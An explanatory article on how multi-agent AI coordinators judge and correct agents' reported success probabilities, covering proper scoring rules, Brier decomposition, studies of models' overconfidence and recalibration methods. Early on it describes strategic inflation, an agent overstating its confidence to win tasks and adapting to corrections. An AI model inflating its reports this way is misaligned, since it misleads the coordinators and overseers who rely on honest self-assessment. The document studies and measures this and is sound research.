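# Calibrated confidence in multi-agent systems: task allocation, weighted voting and bidding by reported reliability

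## What a reported success probability is and how to judge it

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that share work. Each agent is an AI model together with its tools and instructions, and it can attempt a task or answer a question. A coordinator, usually another program and sometimes a person, decides which agent acts or which answer to accept. To decide, it can ask every agent for a reported confidence p, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that the agent will succeed or that its answer is correct. The later outcome y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For programming tasks, automatic tests normally determine y.

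The simplest use of p is assignment, where the coordinator gives the task to the agent that looks most likely to succeed, with some allowance for cost. If several agents have already answered the same question, p can weight their votes, as in *MARGIN* (Armstrong, 2026), which combines the answers of a pool of language models. When agents bid for work, p affects the price they ask. An agent paid only on success has to ask for more when success is less likely, and *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) uses this principle to compute bids from agents' own forecasts. All three uses assume that p tracks the agent's true success rate on tasks of that kind, which isn't guaranteed because an agent can report any number.

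Take three agents and a task that is worth $10 to the coordinator if somebody completes it.

| Agent | True success rate | Reported confidence | Cost of an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | $1.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.95 | $1.00 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.55 | $1.00 |

The true success rate is how often an agent succeeds over a long run of such tasks, and each agent gives the same report every time. The coordinator sees only the last two columns. The agents' order by true success rate is A, C, B, but ranking them by report gives B, A, C, which puts the least reliable agent first.

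The table doesn't show why B reports 0.95. B may overestimate its chance of success, which is honest overconfidence, or it may report more than it believes in order to get the job, which is strategic inflation. The coordinator sees the same number either way, but the difference affects how to correct the reports, because an agent that inflates on purpose can react to whatever correction the coordinator applies.

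### Calibration

An agent is calibrated when its stated probabilities match frequencies. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, give the plain version: among all cases with a forecast of about 0.80, the event ought to happen about 80% of the time. In symbols,

P(y = 1 | p = s) = s, for every value s that the agent reports.

Agent A meets this condition. B overstates by 0.35 and C understates by 0.15.

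One outcome cannot show that an agent is miscalibrated. If A is calibrated and reports 0.80, it should still fail one time in five. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. On 15 occasions the forecaster put the chance of rain between 40 and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%. Taken together, those forecasts were a little low, though 15 is a small sample.

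The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the reports into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average report and the share of successes, then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its number of cases:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |success rateₖ − average reportₖ|

Suppose an agent reports a success probability of 0.9 on 60 tasks and completes 45 of them, and reports 0.6 on another 40 tasks and completes 26. Its success rates are 0.75 and 0.65, so the gaps between reported and actual success are 0.15 and 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the tasks gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

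The ECE depends on the bins, so it is hard to interpret without knowing them. If all 100 of those tasks go into one wide bin, the average report is 0.78 and the success rate is 0.71, so the ECE falls to 0.07. It falls only because the agent overstated its chances on the first group and understated them on the second, and the two errors partly cancel when the groups are combined. The choice of bins also matters in practice. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got three drastically different pictures of its calibration.

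### The Brier score, and why honesty minimises it

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average of (p − y)², the squared difference between report and outcome, and lower is better. A report of 0.8 costs 0.04 if the agent succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. An agent that answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original definition of 1950 adds up the squared errors for both outcomes and comes to twice this figure, as Silva Filho and colleagues point out, so published numbers are not always on the same scale.)

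The score's main attraction is that an agent cannot improve its expected result by misreporting. Say an agent believes its chance of success is q and reports r. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = r² − 2qr + q = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the report. The other term, (r − q)², is zero when r = q and positive otherwise. So an agent that believes q expects to lose (r − q)² by reporting r instead, and its best report is q. A scoring rule is proper if an agent's belief is always a best report, and strictly proper if it is the only best report.

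Squaring matters here. Replace the penalty with the plain distance |r − y|, which looks just as reasonable, and the expected penalty becomes

q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r = q + (1 − 2q)r.

The expected penalty is a straight line in r. It slopes downward when q is above one half, so the best report is 1, and upward when q is below one half, so the best report is 0. An agent that believes it has a 0.6 chance of success expects a penalty of 0.48 if it reports 0.6, 0.41 if it reports 0.95 and 0.40 if it reports 1. A coordinator that scored its agents this way would be training them to exaggerate or rewarding them for it.

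The logarithmic score is also proper. It gives a penalty of −ln r after a success and −ln(1 − r) after a failure, and it punishes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score. A failure after a report of 0.95 has a penalty of 3.0, compared with 0.90 under the Brier score, and a failure after a report of exactly 1 has an infinite penalty. Simple right-or-wrong scoring is more lenient. It records only whether the report fell on the correct side of one half, so it would treat B's 0.95 and an honest 0.60 as the same forecast. Dimitriadis and colleagues class it as proper but not strictly proper.

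A proper score rewards an agent for reporting what it believes, though, and that belief can be wrong. If B believes its success probability is 0.95, then 0.95 is its best report under the Brier score, and it will keep losing 0.1225 per task with no incentive to change until it learns that it is overconfident. An agent may also gain more from winning the task than from scoring well, which complicates any scheme that rewards agents for their scores.

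The expected Brier scores of the three agents follow from the same formula, with the true success rate in place of the belief. A scores 0.16, B 0.3625 and C 0.2325. B would score better, at 0.25, by reporting 0.5 every time. These scores don't rank the agents by honesty or self-knowledge. If B switched to a perfectly accurate 0.60, it would score 0.24, still worse than C with its misleading 0.55, because outcomes at 60% are harder to predict than outcomes at 70%. For this sort of reason, Fradkin and Krishnan report each model's Brier score relative to a forecaster that always states the base rate.

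### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

The algebra that proved the score proper also takes it apart. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, a 2026 paper on AI-assisted decisions, goes through it bin by bin. Let wₖ be the share of cases with report pₖ, let qₖ be the success rate among them, and let ȳ be the success rate overall. Within a bin the expected penalty is (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ), just as before. Averaging over bins and rewriting the second part around ȳ gives

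Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The first sum, called reliability, measures how far reports are from observed frequencies, so a lower value is better despite the name. The second sum, resolution, measures how far the success rates in the different bins spread around the average. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) identifies resolution with the variance that the reports would have after a perfect correction. Uncertainty, ȳ(1 − ȳ), depends only on the overall success rate, not on the forecasts. The split goes back to Murphy in 1973, and *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) shows that strictly proper scores in general can be split in the same way. For the Brier score, the split is exact when reports take a limited set of values, as when an agent answers in round percentages.

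Suppose agent A attempts 200 tasks and completes 95 of the 100 routine ones and 65 of the 100 hard ones, so its overall success rate is again 80%. A reports 0.80 on every task. The table compares this with two other ways A could have reported on the same tasks. It includes AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher report than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half.

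| Report on routine tasks | Report on hard tasks | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.1600 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.0208 | 0.0225 | 0.1583 |

A's constant report of 0.80 has a perfect ECE but contains no information about which tasks will fail. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) warns about this case and for that reason reports ECE alongside the Brier score and AUROC. If C succeeds on 70% of both sorts of task, then C is the better choice for the hard half, but a coordinator cannot tell this from A's reports.

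Reports of 0.99 and 0.85 have the opposite fault, since they separate the routine tasks from the hard ones as well as accurate reports would, but both are too high. AUROC is unaffected by this error because, as *Last Step Matters* (2026) notes, it depends on how the scores rank and not on their absolute values. The Brier score penalizes the error, but it rates these inflated reports almost the same as the constant 0.80, and only the split shows that the two have different faults. A coordinator with records of past outcomes could learn to read 0.85 as 0.65 and recover the full benefit. It could not correct a constant 0.80 in this way, because the report is the same for routine and hard tasks.

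The split also gives a minimum standard. Always reporting the overall success rate gives a Brier score equal to the uncertainty term, so *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. For the inflated reports, resolution is higher by 0.0017.

### Before the attempt and after the answer

An agent's reported confidence can mean at least two things. One is a success forecast, made before the agent attempts the task, which Finlay and colleagues define as P(correct | task), an average over all the attempts the agent might make. Another is answer confidence, reported once the agent has an answer. They define this as P(correct | task, reasoning, answer), which concerns only the attempt the agent made.

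A success forecast and an answer confidence can differ a lot without either being wrong. Suppose an agent solves a certain problem in 7 runs out of 10. The ideal success forecast is 0.7 on every run. If the agent can recognise its own mistakes, the ideal answer confidence is near 1 on the seven correct runs and near 0 on the other three. Finlay and colleagues train a model to produce both numbers, and they therefore score the forecast against the share of correct runs on that problem and the answer confidence against the result of the particular run.

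The distinction is older than current agents. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, separates P(True), the probability that a proposed answer is correct, from P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any particular answer. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applies P(IK) to long coding tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, estimates the chance of success before work starts, when it can read the code but not run it; a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through; and after the first agent has proposed a change. In one case, the second agent estimated 45% beforehand and 82% after seeing the finished change, which then failed, so an estimate made with more information is not always more accurate.

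An estimate made during a run can forecast either the current step or the final result. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) chooses the final result, arguing that long tasks have many valid routes and that "was this step correct?" often has no clear answer.

Assignment and bidding need success forecasts, because the coordinator has to choose before anybody has done the work. *MarketBench* prompts for such a forecast, the probability of completing the task correctly in one attempt. Voting needs answer confidence. For simplicity, the running example uses 0.80, 0.95 and 0.55 as both. Real agents would give two different sets of numbers, and an agent's good record on one is weak evidence about its reliability on the other.

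### Where the number comes from

Most often the agent states its probability of success directly, as a percentage, a score out of ten or a phrase such as "fairly sure". This works with any model, including those that a company offers only over the internet and whose internals are hidden. One of its failure modes is that the agent may not give a usable number. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* counts a missing or garbled report as 0.5, which is reasonable but records a forecast that no agent made.

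A second source is the model's token probabilities. A language model generates text in small pieces, called tokens, and computes a probability for each candidate token. On a multiple-choice question, one can read off the probability of the option the model picked. In other settings, token probabilities are harder to use because, as Finlay and colleagues note, they measure how likely the next token is rather than how likely the answer is to be right.

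One can also run the model several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how far they agree. This requires several attempts, so it is of little use when the coordinator wants to know whether a single attempt is worth making. Agreement also does not establish correctness, since a model can make the same mistake every time. The remaining option is a trained readout, which learns from past outcomes to estimate the probability of success from the task, the agent's behaviour or the model's internal state. Anthropic's P(IK) was an early version in which the model itself learned to make the prediction. It performed well overall but had trouble staying calibrated on new kinds of task.

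*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for 30 models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation across individual questions of only 0.135. The correlation was low partly because many models gave nearly the same high score to everything, as a constant forecaster does. Neither measure is a standard for checking the other, and the paper notes that token probabilities are often miscalibrated too. A coordinator should therefore not compare a stated 0.8 from one agent with a token probability of 0.8 from another until it has checked both against outcomes.

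### Why each agent needs its own check

Two agents that report in the same way can still have different success rates when they report 0.80. Suppose each reports 0.80 on 100 tasks, and one completes 95 while the other completes 65. Together they complete 160 of 200, so the pooled reports are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But a coordinator that treats equal reports as equal will choose between the agents at random when it should always pick the first. As with A's constant 0.80, the average is correct but hides the difference the coordinator needs, which here is between agents rather than tasks.

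In the running example, the individual errors of A, B and C are 0, +0.35 and −0.15, which only partly cancel. Their average report is 0.77 and their average success rate is 0.70, so the overstatement for the system as a whole is a modest 0.07.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) develops the general remedy for predictions about people. A lender could predict that every resident of a poor neighbourhood will repay at the neighbourhood's average rate. Those predictions would be calibrated but would still harm every resident who was a good risk. The paper's stronger requirement, multicalibration, is calibration within every subgroup in a chosen collection, where the subgroups may overlap. For a coordinator, the obvious subgroups are the individual agents, then each agent on each kind of task.

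How much this matters in practice varies. Armstrong found a bad case with 18 models on BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where the models with higher average confidence tended to be less accurate. When one model answered a problem correctly and another answered it incorrectly, picking the more confident model did worse than chance. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) reports a milder problem with confidence estimates from an outside predictor trained on other agents' coding runs. The predictor's errors were similar for most pairs of agents, with median differences of 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for predictions of failure. But its predictions of success for GPT-5 mini and of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were off by about 0.14 and 0.11 respectively. These two errors persisted through repeated checks,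 and an average over all ten agents would have hidden them. They did not clearly reappear on a second benchmark, so they may be due to that set of tasks as much as to the agents.

Checking each agent separately requires enough outcomes from each one. With a true success rate of 0.7, the observed rate has a standard error of about 0.10 after 20 tasks and 0.05 after 100. Twenty outcomes would be enough to detect an error as large as B's, but detecting C's error of 0.15 would take closer to 100. If the record is divided further, by kind of task or level of confidence, each part needs that many outcomes of its own.

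## How well AI agents predict their own success

Success forecasts can go wrong in three ways that matter to a coordinator. An agent's forecasts may be too high or too low on average. They may discriminate poorly, giving similar probabilities to tasks the agent will complete and tasks it will fail. And when several agents forecast the same task, their forecasts may rank the agents incorrectly. These faults can occur separately. For example, if every agent overstated its chances by ten percentage points, the forecasts would be too high on average but would still rank the agents correctly.

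### Six models on 93 programming tasks

For *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan collected forecasts from six models on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite. This benchmark consists of real issues from about a dozen open-source Python projects, with tests that check whether a fix works. Each model saw the issue and the test commands, then forecast its success on a single attempt and the number of tokens it would use. The pass rates come from separate runs in which the models could use a shell, run tests and revise their work.

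| Model | Pass rate | Mean forecast | Average error (points) | Forecast tokens ÷ actual tokens | Brier skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.6% | 92.9% | +12.3 | 0.03 | −0.111 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | −1.6 | 0.35 | +0.018 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | −4.1 | 0.41 | +0.060 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | −13.3 | 0.67 | −0.111 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | −13.9 | 0.09 | −0.305 |
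| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | −17.4 | 0.12 | −0.195 |

Brier skill is the fraction by which a forecast improves on the Brier score of always predicting the base rate. Only the two Claude models had positive skill. Gemini's predicted success rate was 12 percentage points too high, while those of the three GPT models were 13 to 17 points too low. The Claude models' predictions were also slightly low, but a pass rate measured on 93 tasks has a standard error of about four points, so their errors could be due to chance.

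The published figures also give a rough idea of how much information the forecasts hold about individual tasks. Any Brier score splits into the square of the average error and the variance of the errors around that average:

Brier = (mean forecast − pass rate)² + Var(p − y).

GPT-5.2's Brier score works out at about 0.187. Its average error of −0.174 accounts for 0.030 of that. Adding 17.4 points to every forecast would therefore bring the score down to 0.157, almost exactly what GPT-5.2 would get by forecasting 80.6% every time. The same correction brings GPT-5.2-pro level with its base rate and leaves Gemini slightly behind and GPT-5-mini far behind. So most of these models have the wrong average level, and fixing it wouldn't make their forecasts more useful than a constant. (A correction that also narrowed the spread of the forecasts might recover more.)

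Some of the GPT models' underconfidence may come from the set-up, because the forecasting prompt gave the task but didn't describe the tools that the models would have in the later runs. On a 50-task subset, GPT-5.2 solved 37 tasks (74%) with those tools and 24 (48%) in the sparser environment that Fradkin and Krishnan built for their live routing experiment. A forecast of 63% is too low for the first environment and too high for the second.

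The token forecasts were much worse. Gemini forecast about 1,800 tokens and used about 56,000, and even the closest model, GPT-5.2-pro, forecast only two thirds of its actual use. Fradkin and Krishnan report the median ratio of estimated to actual tokens as 0.02 in their main text but 0.19 in an appendix, for the same prompt. The per-model ratios range from 0.03 to 0.67, which fits 0.19 better. At either median, an agent that priced its work from its own token forecast would leave out most of the cost.

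### Showing a model its own record

Fradkin and Krishnan then put a short "self-knowledge card" in front of the same prompt. The card showed the model's pass rate on the other tasks in the set, its mean forecast, the gap between the two and its usual error on tokens. If the model had tried at least five other tasks from the same software project, the card had a separate line for that project. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's card for one task from the mathematics library SymPy showed an overall pass rate of 81.5% against a mean forecast of 76.6%, and a pass rate of 85.7% on 21 other SymPy tasks against a mean forecast of 68.0%. In the prompt, they instructed the model to start from this history and move away from it where the task gave a reason to.

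Across the six models, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.1065 to 0.0616 and the mean Brier score from 0.1835 to 0.1693. The mean forecast rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the pass rate of 79.0%. Token forecasts improved only slightly, from a median ratio of 0.19 to 0.25.

The card seems to have helped mainly by correcting each model's average confidence. The mean of the squares of the six average errors in the table is 0.0141, and the Brier score improved by 0.0142. This match is only suggestive, because Fradkin and Krishnan published only pooled results for the card. Even with the card, Brier skill was −0.022, which means the models did slightly worse than a forecaster who always predicted the overall pass rate, even though each model had been given its own pass rate.

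### Average forecasts on harder work

Other studies have mostly found overconfidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. They turned off extended reasoning because it could let a model solve a short task before forecasting. Their prompt warned that a failure after a positive prediction would have very serious consequences, but every model still overestimated its success rate. Overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose among the Claude models, but showed no trend among the Llama or GPT models.

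Three studies from 2026 used longer or harder tasks:

- Kaddour and colleagues took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines on average, spread over about four files.
- Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared a large model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B (a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B). The tasks require work at a computer's command line and come from two benchmarks, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model attempted each task up to 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its true success rate than a single run.
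- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. The model listed 100 problems that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving, gave a probability for each, and then worked on them for up to three weeks. After an audit, 87 problems were clearly stated and still open at the time of the forecast.

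| Study | Tasks | Model | Mean forecast | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% |
| | | Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% |
| | | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% |
| | | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% |
| | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% |
| | | Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% |
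| | | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | Open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

(The mean forecasts in the first nine rows come from adding the published overconfidence to the success rate.)

Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly calibrated on SWE-bench Lite but overestimated its success rate by 37 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro. Its success rate was 54 points lower on Pro, the harder benchmark, but its mean forecast was only about 12 points lower. Gemini's forecast was higher on the harder tasks. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and tools. Still, it suggests that whether a model overestimates or underestimates its success depends as much on the difficulty of the tasks as on the model. For example, an agent that forecasts about 70% whatever the task will be underconfident on an easy benchmark and overconfident on a hard one.

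The command-line tasks are a fairer test of this because the prompt stayed the same, and there the models' forecasts did respond to difficulty. Between TBLite and Terminal-Bench 2.1, success rates fell by about 10, 24 and 20 points for GLM-5.2, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, and mean forecasts fell by about 9, 22 and 17. The models still greatly overstated their chances of success, but the size of the overstatement hardly changed between benchmarks, so a coordinator could correct it much more easily than an error that changes with every new set of tasks.

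The 51-point gap on open conjectures may well overstate GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's average error over all open problems in the field. The model chose these problems because it rated its own chances highly, and choosing on high forecasts tends to pick out overestimates. Still, its forecasts add up to about 54 expected solutions, and it found 9.

Models show a similar bias when they only decide whether to do the work. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), each model chose whether to solve or delegate each question. Every model chose to solve more questions than it answered correctly, and some chose to solve nearly every question.

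### Telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones

In most studies, agents' forecasts distinguish success from failure better than chance, but only weakly. On SWE-bench Pro, Kaddour and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5's and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro's, where 0.5 is chance. The sample was only 100 tasks, so the 95% intervals for the first two run from about 0.5 to nearly 0.8. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could vary little between tasks.

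GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did somewhat better on the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714, despite its very large average error. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given a probability of at least 0.75, and 5 of the other 70. Khaitan and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are useful for deciding which problems to try but badly wrong as probabilities. That seems right, though the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10 because only nine problems were solved, and some of those shared a method of proof.

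Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model a sequence of nine contracts to write Python functions, paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. Half the contracts came from tasks the tested models could solve, and half from tasks they could not. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could solve would average $0.50 per contract offered. Before deciding whether to accept each contract, the model saw its earlier attempts and their results.

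GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, however; it earned more because it became more cautious about all contracts. The same was largely true of the other models whose profits rose. All the models continued to forecast an average success rate above 50%, even after failing half the time. As with the self-knowledge card, a record of past results improved the overall level of the forecasts but did little to help the models distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail.

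### Comparing forecasts from different agents

Some agents are more overconfident than others, which makes overconfidence more harmful to task assignment. On SWE-bench Pro, Gemini 3 Pro had by far the highest mean forecast and the lowest success rate, like agent B in the running example. A coordinator that gave each task to the agent with the highest forecast would send nearly every task to Gemini, although GPT-5.2-Codex would have completed more than 1.5 times as many.

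*MarketBench* found a milder version of this problem. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 each passed 80.6% of the tasks, but their mean forecasts were 76.5%, 92.9% and 63.2% respectively. Ranking them by forecast would wrongly put Gemini about 30 points ahead of GPT-5.2. On the command-line tasks, GLM-5.2 forecast the most successes and achieved the most on both benchmarks, but Qwen3.5-9B forecast more successes than Tmax-9B and achieved fewer. Training had improved Tmax-9B's performance without raising its forecasts above those of the model it started from.

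A coordinator has to choose an agent for each task, and averages can hide how good the forecasts are on a single task. Suvarna and colleagues describe one task, building a web service with login tokens, where GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, the forecasts did identify the better model. The model that forecast 96% succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts, and the one that forecast 18% succeeded in 1. Both tasks were hand-picked, so they don't show how often each outcome happens. Armstrong tested 18 models and found that the more confident ones tended to be less accurate, which suggests that cases where forecasts fail to identify the better model aren't rare.

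### Forecasts during and after the work

Agents' forecasts of their own success usually improve little, if at all, as they work on a task and learn more about it. Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models up to 70 tool calls on each of 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new forecast after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Discrimination, the ability to tell tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, was significantly better at the end than at the start for four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved early and then got worse, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and later rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Models with extended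 reasoning did no better than models without it.

Kaddour and colleagues instead found that confidence fell during a run. Claude Opus 4.5's mean estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate of 27%. This was the clearest case of underconfidence in either study of mid-task estimates. But its estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within five points of each other, so the drop gave almost no information about which runs would succeed. Gemini's mean estimate also fell, from 87% to 67%, but its discrimination between successful and failed runs rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

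Differences in the two studies' methods, models and tasks could explain the disagreement. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model to review the partial run and prompted it to look for signs of confusion. A coordinator can't assume that confidence will drift in a particular direction as work goes on.

In *Last Step Matters*, the agents' mean confidence fell from 77% halfway through long tasks to 65% at the end, still 34 points above their 31% success rate. Scores that pool forecasts from every step should be read with care because, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* points out, they mix foresight with differences in task difficulty and in how far a run has progressed.

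Seeing the finished work did not help much either. When Kaddour and colleagues showed the reviewing model a proposed fix, its estimated chance of success was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude, all far too high. AUROC was lower than for estimates made before the work began for all three models, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Telling the reviewer to search for bugs before giving a number reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The estimates for GPT fell about equally on good and bad fixes. Those for Claude and Gemini fell further on bad fixes, which would mean better discrimination if the result held up in a larger sample.

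*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covered more models, testing 15 on two benchmarks. According to Fradkin and Krishnan, it measured confidence in an answer that already existed, which makes it more relevant to voting than to assignment. The paper found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, and it named predictability as one of two areas that most need research. It summarizes predictability as one minus the Brier score, a measure that can rise with accuracy even if agents get no better at predicting their own success.

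### Stated confidence and internal signals

Zhang and colleagues found a weak correlation between models' stated confidence and their token probabilities, so the two often disagree. Token probabilities therefore may not be a reliable check on stated confidence, although the 2022 work on P(True) and P(IK) had encouraged the idea that models hold usable information about their own correctness. Zhang's study concerns answer confidence in open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, so it is only indirect evidence about success forecasts.

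Each model stated its confidence as a score from 0 to 10. The correlation was 0.135 across individual questions and 0.48 across averages for whole settings (one model, one task and one prompt). Much of the increase comes from mixing two groups. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, have low values on both measures, while instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, have high values on both. The correlation was 0.26 within the base models and about zero within the instruction-tuned models.

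Instruction tuning also made the stated scores less accurate, with an average ECE of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for base models. Practical agents nearly always run on instruction-tuned models, so the higher figure is the relevant one. Among base models, the stated scores of larger models tended to follow their token probabilities more closely, but larger instruction-tuned models showed no such improvement.

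Criticism, praise and irrelevant text placed before the question all raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its relation to the token probabilities. Asking the model to reflect its internal probabilities made no significant difference. Scores that were more spread out followed the token probabilities better from question to question, but were further from them in value. Such scores can be useful for ranking or for weighting votes, which Zhang and colleagues tried in a small experiment, even though they are wrong as probabilities.

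An agent's stated confidence may still predict its decisions well. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, a cut-off on stated probability, allowed to vary with the model's earnings so far, predicted nearly all of its decisions to accept or decline. Barkan and colleagues take this as evidence that the models report their confidence reliably, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Each model wrote its probability and then its decision in the same reply, and a model that had just written "90%" was unlikely to decline the contract.

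## Correcting reported confidence from past results

If a coordinator keeps a record of what each agent reported and how each task turned out, it can learn how each agent's reported confidence relates to its actual success rate and adjust new reports to match. This is called recalibration. In the running example, a long enough record would show that B completes 60% of the tasks on which it reports 0.95, and the coordinator would then treat B's 0.95 as 0.60. A stays at 0.80 and C rises to 0.70, so the corrected reports rank the agents correctly as A, C, B. The agents needn't know about this correction because the coordinator makes it, whereas the self-knowledge card required the models to correct their own reports.

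### Three standard corrections

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared the usual methods on networks that classify images and documents. The simplest is histogram binning. The coordinator sorts past reports into bins and replaces each new report with the success rate in its bin:

corrected report = successes in the bin / reports in the bin.

Platt scaling and temperature scaling fit a smooth curve instead. Both work with log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 0 for a report of 0.5, 2.20 for 0.9 and −2.20 for 0.1. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds back into a probability. The two corrections are

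Platt scaling: g(s) = σ(a · logit(s) + b)

Temperature scaling: g(s) = σ(logit(s) / T).

The coordinator chooses a and b, or T, to minimise the logarithmic score on past outcomes. Guo and colleagues apply the formulas to a network's internal scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, apply them as a coordinator would, to probabilities that a language model states in words. Reports of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so Afrin and Shihab first move them very slightly toward 0.5.

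Take the agent that reported 0.9 on 60 tasks and completed 45, and reported 0.6 on 40 tasks and completed 26. Histogram binning reads its 0.9 as 0.75 and its 0.6 as 0.65. For Platt scaling, the log-odds of the reports are 2.197 and 0.405, and those of the success rates are 1.099 and 0.619. A straight line through the two points has

a = (1.099 − 0.619) / (2.197 − 0.405) = 0.27 and b = 1.099 − 0.27 × 2.197 ≈ 0.51.

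Temperature scaling has only one number to adjust, and the best fit is T ≈ 1.9.

| Report | Observed success rate | Histogram binning | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | no cases yet | no estimate | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Temperature scaling moves the 0.6 in the wrong direction. A temperature above 1 moves every report towards 0.5 and a temperature below 1 moves every report away from it, so no temperature can lower one report above 0.5 and raise another. This hardly mattered for Guo and colleagues' classifiers, which were simply too confident. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on a set of photographs in 100 categories, while histogram binning cut it to 2.7%. An agent whose reports are too low on both hard and easy tasks, as those of some of the GPT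 models were on SWE-bench Lite, needs the extra term b.

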